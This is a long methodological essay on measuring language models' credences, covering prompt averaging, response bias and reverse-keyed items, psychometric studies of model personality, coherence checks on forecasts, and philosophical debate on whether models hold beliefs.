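If rewording a question changes the model's answer, it is unclear what an average of its confidence scores measures. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes Prompt Ensembles, a method that rewords a question several times, lets the model answer each version, calculates a confidence for each answer from its token probabilities, and takes the mean. Suppose three versions lead to "Vienna" with a confidence of 0.9 and two lead to "Prague" with 0.8. The mean is 0.86,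 but this isn't the model's credence in either answer. To measure a credence, a researcher has to fix the proposition and reword only the question about it, as the study of DeepSeek and Sonnet did by keeping the answers fixed.

The mean also depends on the scale. Reports of 50 and 99 per cent average to about 75 per cent as probabilities and 91 per cent as log-odds. The random-error equation requires log-odds, but averaging them gives great weight to a single extreme report.

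In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) applied the method to questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, using two versions of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Spelling "organisation" with an s or a z, or writing "God" without a capital, sometimes changed the probabilities of the answers. She therefore wrote 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question and averaged the probability of each answer option across them. The averages were steadier but still skewed towards options such as "very important", which she corrected for separately.

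Averaging also moved the models' overall position on a scale from traditional to secular values. The smaller version went from 0.29 with single prompts to 0.59 with sets of paraphrases, and the larger one from 0.35 to 0.60. Random errors would not be expected to shift both models by similar amounts in the same direction. The single prompts probably had a common slant, which the paraphrases diluted. Johnson rejects the idea that sensitivity to prompts is "noise around an otherwise fixed inner state", and sees the answer as a product of the interaction.

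The list of answer options can matter as much as the question. In Johnson's example, a model asked about family gives "very important" 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. When the option "not at all important" is removed, the figures become 75 and 15 per cent, even though that option had attracted little support. The odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1. Twenty paraphrases with the same list of options would all share this effect, so their average would be precise but would still depend on the list.

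Averaging doesn't always help, even with strong models. In the study of DeepSeek and Sonnet, a fixed averaging formula improved some measures for DeepSeek and worsened most of them for Sonnet, but none of the changes was clearly larger than chance. Additional answers often repeated the original mistake. All three agreed with it in four of the nine DeepSeek errors that the study examined and in two of the eight Sonnet errors. These errors included false claims about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. If a model is confident of something false, averaging its answers measures that confidence more accurately but doesn't correct the mistake.

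## Bias that averaging does not remove

Averaging reduces only errors that vary between prompts. It can't remove a response bias such as the small Qwen models' tendency to report at least 90 per cent confidence whatever the question. Surveys usually address this kind of bias by reversing the wording of some questions.

### A constant error

The equation for a language model's report needs one more term, a response bias b with the same value in every prompt:

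log-odds of the reported probability = credence + b + random error

Suppose that some prompts ask about P and others about not-P, the claim that P is false. A coherent respondent who gives P a probability of 0.80 gives not-P 0.20. These are 1.39 and −1.39 in log-odds, so moving from P to not-P reverses the sign of the credence. It doesn't reverse the sign of the bias:

log-odds reported for P = credence + b + random error

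log-odds reported for not-P = −credence + b + random error

A prompt about not-P is a reverse-keyed item, meaning that agreement indicates disbelief in P. In a personality test, agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less of the trait. Half the difference between the average answers to the P prompts and the not-P prompts gives the credence, and half the sum of those averages gives the bias.

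For example, the prompts about P might average 1.39 in log-odds (a probability of 0.80) and the prompts about not-P might average 0 (a probability of 0.50). The credence in P is then 0.69 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.67. The bias is also 0.69, which doubles the odds of whatever the prompt asks about.

A researcher who used only prompts about P would get 0.80. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1, a hundred such prompts give a 95 per cent interval from 0.77 to 0.83, which excludes the correct figure. More prompts would narrow the interval around 0.80.

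Adding a few reverse-keyed prompts helps only a little. If r is the share of prompts about not-P, and the researcher reverses the sign of their answers before averaging everything together, the result is

credence + (1 − 2r) × b

With one prompt in five about not-P, the average log-odds is 1.11, a probability of 0.75. The bias cancels completely only when the two kinds of prompt have equal weight. A researcher with unequal numbers of each can average each kind separately and take half the difference between the two averages.

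Reliability doesn't reveal this kind of bias. If b is the same for every proposition, it raises every report by the same amount and leaves the correlation between two sets of prompts unchanged. Smolin and Wilder's concordance scores wouldn't detect it either, just as they didn't detect the weaker models' reluctance to bet.

### Personality tests for 56 models

The most thorough study of response bias in language models is about personality and attitudes to risk, not credences. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The inventory measures five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. For neuroticism, it has 33 items such as "I worry about things" and 27 reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool".

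Their equation has the same form as the one for credences. If the trait is measured from the midpoint of the scale, which is 3, then

answer = 3 ± trait + bias + random error

with a plus sign for ordinary items and a minus sign for reverse-keyed ones. Someone who averages 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm items has a trait score of +1 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 0 and a bias of +1.

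The equation also predicts the covariance of the two averages across respondents. The trait moves the averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so their covariance is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The averages therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positively if they differ more in bias.

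| Correlation between ordinary and reverse-keyed averages | People | Models | Models, without those that always gave the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item. Leaving them out weakens the positive correlations but doesn't change their sign.

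The share of the systematic variance that comes from bias is half the sum of 1 and a correlation. That share is 9 to 16 per cent among people and 81 to 90 per cent among models, so the models' average scores differ mostly because some models tend to give high numbers and others low ones.

Difficulty with negation seems unlikely to explain the models' biases. Reverse-keyed items often contain "not", but when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without a negation, the correlations changed by at most 0.08. Flattery is also an unlikely cause, because it should bias all the models in the same direction, and their biases went in both directions.

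### How bias produces reliability

The study also covered 24 measures of risk preference, from questionnaires to choices between lotteries. In a lottery task, the equivalent of reverse keying is to make the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others. Some of the 29 measures had no reverse-keyed items, while in others half the items were reverse-keyed.

Across these measures, the models' answers to different items agreed less when a measure had more reverse-keyed items. The correlation was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the usual reliability coefficient for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider very good. On balanced measures it fell to about zero, and on one task it was −0.52.

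Suppose item scores have a variance of 1 across models, with 0.1 from the trait, 0.5 from bias and 0.4 from random error. Any two items worded in the same direction correlate at 0.6, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of ten has a reliability of 0.94. But five sixths of the variance the items share is bias. After the researcher reverses the scores of the reverse-keyed items, an ordinary item and a reverse-keyed one correlate at 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4. In a long balanced test, about half the pairs are of each kind, so the average correlation is only about 0.1.

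A researcher can therefore produce almost any profile by choosing the items. A model with no trait and a bias of +1 scores 4 for neuroticism on the worry items alone and 2 on the calm items alone. Meyer and colleagues calculated every model's profile both ways. On their index of average bias, the average person scored 0.09, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open models averaged 0.48. No model scored below 0.15. The scores for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 also moved substantially between the two sets of items.

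### Bigger models and other objections

The bias was only weakly related to model size. Among the 46 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the magnitude of the bias correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters at −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but a sample of 46 models would usually be too small to detect a true correlation this weak. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, their typical bias matched a single person's, although part of a person's apparent bias is random error. Only ten proprietary models were queried, in April and May 2026, which is too few to say much about the strongest systems, and Meyer and colleagues treat those results as descriptive.

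The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is also a share of the differences between models. If training had made all the models equally agreeable, agreeableness would add nothing to those differences, and a small bias could account for nearly all of them. A strong shared trait doesn't explain the figure, because the models' estimated traits were close to the midpoint. But the figure can't be applied to credences, where the differences that matter are between propositions.

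*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (Serapio-García and colleagues, 2025), cited by Meyer and colleagues, reports that personality tests give reliable and valid measurements of language models and that the traits affect the text a model later writes. High reliability is weak support for the tests, since bias alone can produce it. The effect on later text is much better evidence, because a habit of choosing high numbers wouldn't make a model's stories more cheerful. But Meyer and colleagues also cite work on sexism, racism and morality in which models' test scores correlated only weakly with their behaviour.

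The items may be part of the problem. "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life, so a language model may have nothing to report and answer out of habit. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) used a task that models can do. Ten open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, each rated more than 100,000 words five times on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, concrete or morally good the words are. The analysis split the variance in ratings into the part common to all models, each model's constant bias, each model's consistent deviations on particular words, and noise.

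On average, 32.1 per cent of the variance was common to all the models and 16.9 per cent was specific to a model and a word. A model's departures on one quality were also easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 than from other models' departures. So models differ in stable ways that a constant bias can't explain. The 16.9 per cent may still include other habits. A model that avoids both ends of the scale rates pleasant words too low and unpleasant ones too high, and the analysis would count this as views about individual words.

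### Changes that should make no difference

Wording in both directions deals with a bias towards one end of the scale. Other features of a prompt can shift answers as well. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured several at once in 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model to answer two personality questionnaires as if it were a described person. They used five descriptions, and wrote five equivalent versions of each of the following:

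- the wording of the description;
- the instruction that explains the task;
- the wording of the questionnaire item;
- the symbols for the answers, such as 1 to 5, A to E or I to V.

Each item therefore had 625 equivalent prompts for every described person. Only the choice of person ought to affect the answers.

They measured the difference between two sets of answer probabilities by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the five-point scale, to turn one set into the other. On the main questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts typically differed by half a step to a full step, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols had more effect than rewording the person or the item, so a researcher who paraphrased only the question would have varied one of the parts that mattered least.

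Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each component explained. For most models and most items, the four components that should have made no difference together explained more than the choice of person did. Larger models did better on average, but even at 14 billion parameters, these four components accounted for more than half of the explained variation on some items. These shares depend on the study's design. For example, using five people with more contrasting personalities would have raised the share due to the person. The study also had no human comparison group, and people react to changes of format too.

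They suggest averaging a model's answers over all 625 prompts to remove these effects and comparing the result with human answers, but they didn't test the idea. The crossed design limits how much averaging can remove, because the 625 prompts combine only five versions of each of four components. Suppose that each version shifts the answer by a random amount, with variances of 0.4 for instructions, 0.4 for symbols and 0.1 for each of the two kinds of wording. Averaging divides each variance by 5, so the total falls from 1 to 0.2. With 625 prompts that differed independently in every respect, it would fall to 0.0016. Writing another hundred paraphrases of the item would remove at most 0.02 of the remaining 0.2.

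Schwager and colleagues always listed the answer options from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so any preference for the last option would remain in the average.

### Asking about P and not-P

Researchers have applied the same check to probabilities. If a model has one credence and no bias, the probabilities it gives to a claim and to its negation should add up to 1, apart from random error. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) allows for that error by counting a violation only when the sum differs from 1 by more than a threshold that depends on the amount of noise.

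In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two systems about 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. For instance, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. One system was Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and the other was Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model from Alibaba.

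The sum of Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce. Averaging two runs reduced the gap only to 0.063. With Qwen, the size and direction of the gap depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. When they read it from the tokens "yes" and "no", the gap averaged 0.293 and the sums were usually below 1. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both the claim and its negation. When they asked Qwen to write a probability, the gap averaged 0.122 and the sums were slightly above 1. A model can therefore lean towards no in one format and towards yes in another.

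These data also make it possible to test whether the half-difference removes the bias. Since exactly one label applies, any coherent set of probabilities for the three labels averages one third, and the probabilities for their negations average two thirds. Combining the averages that Li and colleagues report gives the following:

| | Average for "the label is X" (should be 33.3%) | Average for "the label is not X" (should be 66.7%) | Error without balancing | Error after balancing |
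|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 38.0% | 67.4% | +4.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 23.8% | 49.8% | −9.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 34.2% | 71.3% | +0.9 points | −1.9 points |

Balancing claims with their negations more than halved the error in two cases and made a small error larger in the third. It would have removed the error if the bias had been the same for a claim and its negation. If the bias is b1 for claims and b2 for negations, half the difference between the two averages gives the credence plus (b1 − b2)/2. The two averages aren't enough to determine the credence, b1 and b2.

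The same doubt applies to the example with 0.80 and 0.50. If the model answers questions about P without bias but often misreads "not", the credence is 0.80 and the balanced estimate of 0.67 is worse than the simple average. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) makes a related point about forecasts of nested events. If a model gives a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5 per cent than by at least 1 per cent, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Adjusting both to make them consistent can make the better one less accurate.

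The bias probably also varied between propositions. If it were constant and there were no random error, the average gap would equal the average signed deviation from 1. For Qwen's written probabilities, the average gap was 0.122 and the average signed deviation was 0.054. Random error explains part of the difference, and the rest is probably bias that depends on the proposition's subject, which is harder to remove.

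### Large current models

Evidence on the strongest models is thinner and mixed. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its complement added up to almost exactly 1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found incoherent forecasts were common.

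The models received 60 days of returns on a share and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. The measure of incoherence was the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, which is zero if they are coherent. In one example, a model gave 40.00 per cent to a small fall, 38.33 per cent to a small rise and 81.67 per cent to one or the other. The last figure should be 78.33, the sum of the first two. Spreading the gap of 3.34 points over the three forecasts moves each by 1.11 points, and the guaranteed profit is also 1.11 per cent of the amount staked. In general, this profit equals the smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that moves furthest.

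The average adjustment ranged from 0.2 points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The newer Claude and GPT models were in between, so newer and stronger models weren't always more coherent than an older open one. The measure doesn't separate bias from random error, but GPT-OSS-120B had little random error to remove. It gave the same answer in all five runs in 95 per cent of cases, and averaging the runs helped only modestly.

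Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. A number in the prompt acts as a bias if it pulls the probabilities of an event and of its complement in the same direction.

Coherence improved when Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its complement in the same prompt, and became almost perfect when they asked about all 14 events at once. This may help someone who wants consistent forecasts, but it makes coherence a weaker test of bias. A model that has just written 0.80 for an event can write 0.20 for its complement by subtraction, even if the first number is biased. To measure bias, a researcher should ask the two questions in separate conversations.

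### Which prompts to average

A useful set of prompts varies whatever might push the answers in one direction, and gives each direction equal weight. Reversing the claim isn't enough if the model also prefers a particular label. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models lean towards the answer "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, whereas people tend to agree. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the answer scale for every item didn't help. They suggest reversing it for half the items, which nobody has yet tested.

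Crossing the two reversals gives four prompts. Each presents either P or not-P and asks whether it is true or false, with "true" as option A in two prompts and option B in the others. Suppose that, in log-odds, the model's credence in P is 0.7 (a probability of 0.67), its tendency to accept any statement is 0.5, and its preference for option A is 0.4.

| Statement | "True" is option | Log-odds that the model accepts the statement | Probability |
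|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.83 |
| P | B | 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.69 |
| not-P | A | −0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.55 |
| not-P | B | −0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.6 | 0.35 |

Adding the two log-odds for P, subtracting the two for not-P and dividing by 4 gives back 0.7. Since there are four answers and only three unknowns, the design can also test whether the biases simply add. If they do, moving "true" from A to B should lower the log-odds by the same amount for P as for not-P, here 0.8.

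*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses a similar design for questions with known answers. It crosses valid and invalid inferences with plain and negated questions, so that "yes" is correct half the time. It measures bias as accuracy on the "yes" questions minus accuracy on the "no" questions. A model that is right on 95 per cent of the "yes" questions and 35 per cent of the "no" questions has an overall accuracy of 65 per cent and a bias of 0.60.

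A language model assigns a low probability to the text of a claim containing a rare name, whether or not it treats the claim as true. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) therefore compares the claim's probability after a description of factual statements with its probability after a description of non-factual ones. Any error that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor cancels in their ratio.

The set should also include several instructions and answer formats, because these can matter more than paraphrases. It should state the negation in more than one way ("the drug will not pass its trial" and "the drug will fail its trial"). It should include some propositions whose average probability is known in advance, like the three labels, to test whether the bias is the same for claims and negations. Reporting the bias alongside the credence lets readers see how large the correction was. A balanced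 estimate of 0.67 deserves more confidence when it comes from averages of 0.68 and 0.34 than when it comes from 0.80 and 0.50.

Balancing items between P and not-P can't correct a model that uses too little of the scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fill in questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. The answers within one simulated questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19 for the real employees, and telling the models to avoid such biases didn't close the gap between simulated and real answers. The models were answering as other people, so these results are only weak evidence about their own credences. But if a model halves the log-odds of every credence it reports, a credence of 0.90 in P comes out as 0.75 for P and 0.25 for not-P. The two add up to 1, so the estimated bias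 is zero, and the balanced average is still 0.75.

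## What a fitted latent variable shows about belief

A balanced set of prompts can remove a constant bias, and a long one can remove most of the random error, but the resulting estimate may still not be a degree of belief. A model with one latent variable describes how answers correlate, and quite different things inside a respondent could produce the same correlations.

### A cause or a summary

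Several thermometers in a room agree because the temperature of the air causes all their readings. A price index also rises and falls with the prices of bread, rent and petrol, but only because statisticians calculate it from those prices. A latent variable can likewise be a real cause of people's answers or a convenient summary of them.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the usual models of test scores make consistent sense only if the latent variable is real. These models treat each answer as an effect of the variable plus error, and a summary of the answers could not cause them. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they say that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

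Researchers made the scales of economic opinion from the 1990s more like a price index, using principal component analysis to calculate the score from the answers. However, the formula for the true correlation treats the items as effects of one attitude. The scale scores are stable on either reading, but the claim that an economic attitude produces people's answers on health insurance and taxes requires the causal reading. An experiment could help decide between the two. If an attitude causes the answers, persuading people that government wastes money should change their answers on many programmes at once.

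### Differences between respondents

People who exercise a lot have slower resting pulses than people who don't, but anyone's pulse rises during exercise. A pattern across people can therefore be the reverse of what happens within each person. Borsboom and colleagues argue similarly that a latent variable model fitted to differences between people can support the claim that differences in an attitude cause differences in answers, but doesn't describe a process in any one person. To draw conclusions about that process, researchers have to include it in the model.

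The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must act within individuals. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits the argument with making explicit how strong the assumptions behind these models are. On either view, Achen's estimates can't show that a particular voter has a position on foreign aid and consults it when answering an interviewer.

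With a language model, propositions take the place of people, so the fitted model describes differences between propositions. Smolin and Wilder's latent variable ranked patients by risk and predicted the language model's answers about them. The language model might hold one estimate of a patient's risk and use it in all 16 answers, or it might work out the risk afresh for each prompt from the patient's age and medical history. The answers would be consistent in either case, because even separate calculations would start from the same profile.

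For predicting the answers, a calculation that always gives the same result is as useful as a stored number. The difference matters when something changes, because altering one shared estimate would change all 16 answers, while altering one of 16 separate calculations would change only one answer. Researchers can also add a blood-test result to a single patient's profile and see whether all the answers move together. This gives evidence about one case, which a fit across 500 patients can't supply.

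### Four accounts of the same average

Suppose that a model's answers to many prompts about a claim average 55 per cent. At least four accounts could explain this:

- The model has one credence, 0.55, and each answer adds noise.
- It has a range of credences, say from 0.40 to 0.70, and no point in the range has a better claim than the others to be its opinion.
- It has a different credence in each context, such as 0.70 in a medical conversation and 0.40 in a legal one.
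- It has no opinion beforehand and makes up each answer from whatever the prompt contains.

The accounts make different predictions, which follow from their definitions:

| Account | More prompts of the same kind | Two unrelated sets of prompts about one claim | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credence plus noise | Average settles on the credence | Averages approach each other | All answers shift by about the same log-odds |
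| Range without a centre | Average settles somewhere in the range | Averages can stay apart by up to the width of the range | The whole range shifts |
| A credence for each context | Average settles on a mixture of the credences | Averages agree within a context but not between contexts | The shift may not carry over to other contexts |
| Answer made up on the spot | Average settles on the typical response to such prompts | Averages agree only if the sets contain similar cues | The shift depends on how the evidence is worded |

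Comparing the averages of two sets of prompts is more useful for distinguishing the accounts than adding prompts to one set, because a single set's average converges under all of them. If random errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the averages of two sets of 50 prompts will typically differ by 0.2, and those of two sets of 500 by 0.06. A gap of 0.5 that persists with 500 prompts in each set would rule out a single credence with independent noise, provided neither set has a bias of its own.

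The comparison has to be made claim by claim, because a correlation over a list of claims would miss such a gap.

Another test is whether a model's credence shifts by the right amount when it gets new evidence. A blood test that is three times as likely to be positive in a sick patient as in a healthy one should triple the odds of illness, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds and moves a credence of 0.40 to 0.67. If the wording stays the same but the ratio is 30, the log-odds should rise by 3.4. A model that reacts only to the word "positive" would shift by the same amount both times. Dixon found that contradictory evidence moved estimates in the right direction, which is a weaker test.

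Betting can distinguish a range of credences from noise around a single credence, but responses to evidence can't, because evidence that triples the odds moves every credence in the range by the same log-odds. Someone with a single credence of 0.55 should buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true at any price below 55 pence, and sell one at any price above. Someone with a range from 0.40 to 0.70 may refuse to do either at 50, 55 and 60 pence. Noise would make a person switch between buying and selling, but it wouldn't make her refuse both. The weaker models' reluctance to bet looks a little like a range, but a general aversion to betting would explain it too.

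A language model may have stable credences about some claims and not others. It could have a firm credence about the capital of France and make up a probability for a claim about an obscure drug trial. Converse thought voters did the same, holding real opinions on some issues and making up answers on others.

### Doubts about attributing credences

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75 per cent confident, and whether such statements are true. They argue that researchers generally mean these statements literally. Developers who want honest models distinguish between a model that reports its own confidence and one that imitates a well-calibrated person, and this distinction makes no sense unless models have confidence to report. Keeling and Street accept that some engineers who only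 need useful probabilities mean something weaker.

They understand a credence as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. They find it plausible that language models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, models can reason about spaces they have only read about. Degrees of confidence might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Other researchers have used a model's internal activity to predict whether a sentence is true. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the state containing it is a belief, since a desire that correlated with the truth would allow the same prediction.

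Keeling and Street's strongest objections concern measurement. Suppose a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and its probabilities for the first word of its answer are 0.45 for "Yes", 0.15 for "Absolutely", 0.20 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.08 for "triangle". Taking the probability of "Yes" gives a credence of 0.45. Adding the other affirmative word gives 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by the total for affirmative and negative words, 0.80, gives 0.75. Keeling and Street reject all three rules, the last because it ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Nobody knows how to combine the probability of "Probably" with the probabilities of the affirmative words.

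A researcher can avoid much of this by telling the model to answer only "True" or "False", so that nearly all the probability goes to two words. The result still depends on the temperature, a setting that raises or lowers the probability of likely words relative to unlikely ones. Two words with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from the model's training, typically 1, and sampling from all the words.

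Equivalent questions still get different probabilities, so any rule based on one prompt favours that prompt arbitrarily. In a footnote, they consider pooling the answers to many paraphrases, but object that researchers would need an independent reason to think the pooled answers reveal a credence.

The measurement model from survey research gives a reason to pool a language model's answers only if one credence affects all of them, which is the point in dispute. But that assumption can be tested. If a credence inferred from one set of prompts predicts the model's decisions in another and moves by the right amount when evidence arrives, researchers have grounds for pooling. Keeling and Street also ask for a mechanism that guarantees that credences show up in the answers. This seems too demanding, since nobody has identified such a mechanism in people either.

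### Standards for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money and may not want it. Researchers can, however, inspect everything inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and set four standards for calling it a belief:

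- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

A state can meet these standards to different degrees, and neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Researchers had trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had evidently found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence is weak evidence too, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as "this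 is true".

The standard for use comes closest to testing the process inside one respondent. Researchers can change the supposed truth signal and check whether the model starts calling true statements false. If it does, that is evidence that the signal causes the answers and isn't merely correlated with them.

Averaging a model's figures over paraphrases can hide incoherence, because figures that differ from one wording to the next still have an average. A researcher who reports the average should therefore also report how far apart the figures were.

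Behaviour has turned out to be more informative than they expected, which is the best reply to their doubts about it. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the strongest models' decisions followed the stated stakes closely, although nobody paid them. But consistent decisions don't show whether a model is acting on its own view, because a model that plays a character throughout could be perfectly consistent with the character's opinions. A researcher who wants to detect deception needs to know whose view the model is acting on.

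Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must be stable over time. A model with fixed parameters is automatically stable from one day to the next, unlike a person, so the comparable property to test in a model is stability from one context to another.

### Does a belief survive other assumptions?

A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" while also finding it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, would call the belief about Oslo less stable. To score a belief, they have the model assume each other statement it doesn't reject, one at a time, and compute the share under which the belief stays above a threshold. If it does so under 176 of 200 statements, the score is 0.88.

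The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A probe gave each statement a probability of being true, false or neither, where "neither" was for statements about invented things such as the city of Norminsk. The researchers counted statements that the probe classed as true as beliefs, and set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among them. To estimate the effect of an assumption, they gave the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and used another probe to read its internal activity.

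The typical model had an average score of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability (46, 39 and 47 per cent respectively). After allowing for that probability, the same beliefs still tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, with typical correlations of 0.23 to 0.31.

A score below 1 doesn't show that a credence is unstable. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false, so any chance that x is false lowers the probability that the sentence is true. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, P has a probability of 0.48, and x is an unrelated assumption with a 0.20 chance of being false. A perfectly coherent model would give the combined sentence a probability of 0.48 × 0.80, or about 0.38, which is below the threshold. Another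 version of the measure leaves out the "neither" cases, and its scores cluster near 1.

They also checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and then challenged it three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, and the 95 per cent interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36.

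These results count against the view that models make up their answers purely from the wording of the question, because a measure taken inside the network weakly predicted how the model would respond to a challenge. The agreement between models also counts against this view, though Dies and colleagues note that it could come from the statements or the shared method. The study doesn't distinguish between the other accounts. The probe assigns one probability to each statement, so it would produce a single figure even if the model's credence were a range. Fragile beliefs might be ones with a different credence in each context, or ones that the model reports with more noise. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates of support, not as observations of a unique hidden credence.

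### Does the hidden credence obey the rules of probability?

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) defines a model's credence as a latent probability that an answer is correct, without assuming that a model has one. The paper then tests whether a model's confidence could come from any single set of probabilities.

The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which answered each question 16 times. The researchers measured confidence by asking the model how likely its answer was to be right, by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" when it checked the answer, and by counting how many of the 16 answers agreed. Agreement was by far the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 82.5 per cent of the time on agreement, compared with 55.9 per cent on stated confidence.

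The model's stated confidence in different answers to the same question should add up to 1, because only one of them can be right. On 1,500 factual questions, the total missed 1 by an average of 5.06. The total can't be negative, so it must often have been several times too high. Independent noise around one credence can't explain this. The model may form a new opinion in each conversation and endorse whatever answer it has just given, or it may have a response bias towards certainty.

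Agreement adds up to 1 automatically, so Matta and colleagues tested it with two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born. They reasoned that a model shouldn't be more confident about the whole question than about the second step once it knows who the director was, but it was more confident in 31 per cent of cases. The product of its confidence in the two steps also differed from its confidence in the whole question by 0.257 on average.

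These figures are weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem, because a model can have good reason to become less confident when it learns the director's name. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure the director was Smith and knows that Smith was born in Leeds, so it is about 90 per cent confident in "Leeds". If the researcher then tells it that the director was Jones, whose birthplace it doesn't know, its confidence should fall, and so a coherent respondent would fail both tests on this question.

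Sampling adds further errors. If the true shares of agreeing answers were 60 per cent for the whole question and 70 per cent for the second step, the shares estimated from 16 answers to each would be in the wrong order about 22 per cent of the time.

The temperature of 0.5 also distorts the results. A model with credences of 0.80 and 0.75 in the two steps should have a credence of 0.60 in the whole. If each question has one rival answer and replies are one word long, that temperature would turn these into 0.94, 0.90 and 0.69. The product of the first two is then 0.85 rather than 0.69, although the model's credences are coherent.

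Matta and colleagues recognise that a violation could come from an incoherent credence or from sampled answers that don't reflect the credence, and they argue that either makes the scores unfit for uses that need real probabilities. That is a fair warning to users, but as a test of the four accounts, the violations rule out little more than the idea that this model's stated confidence is a single credence plus independent noise. Rewording a question changed the agreement score by 0.163 on average, but a single noisy credence would also produce such changes. To tell whether there is a single credence behind the answers, the researchers would have to average over many rewordings and check whether separate sets gave the same result.

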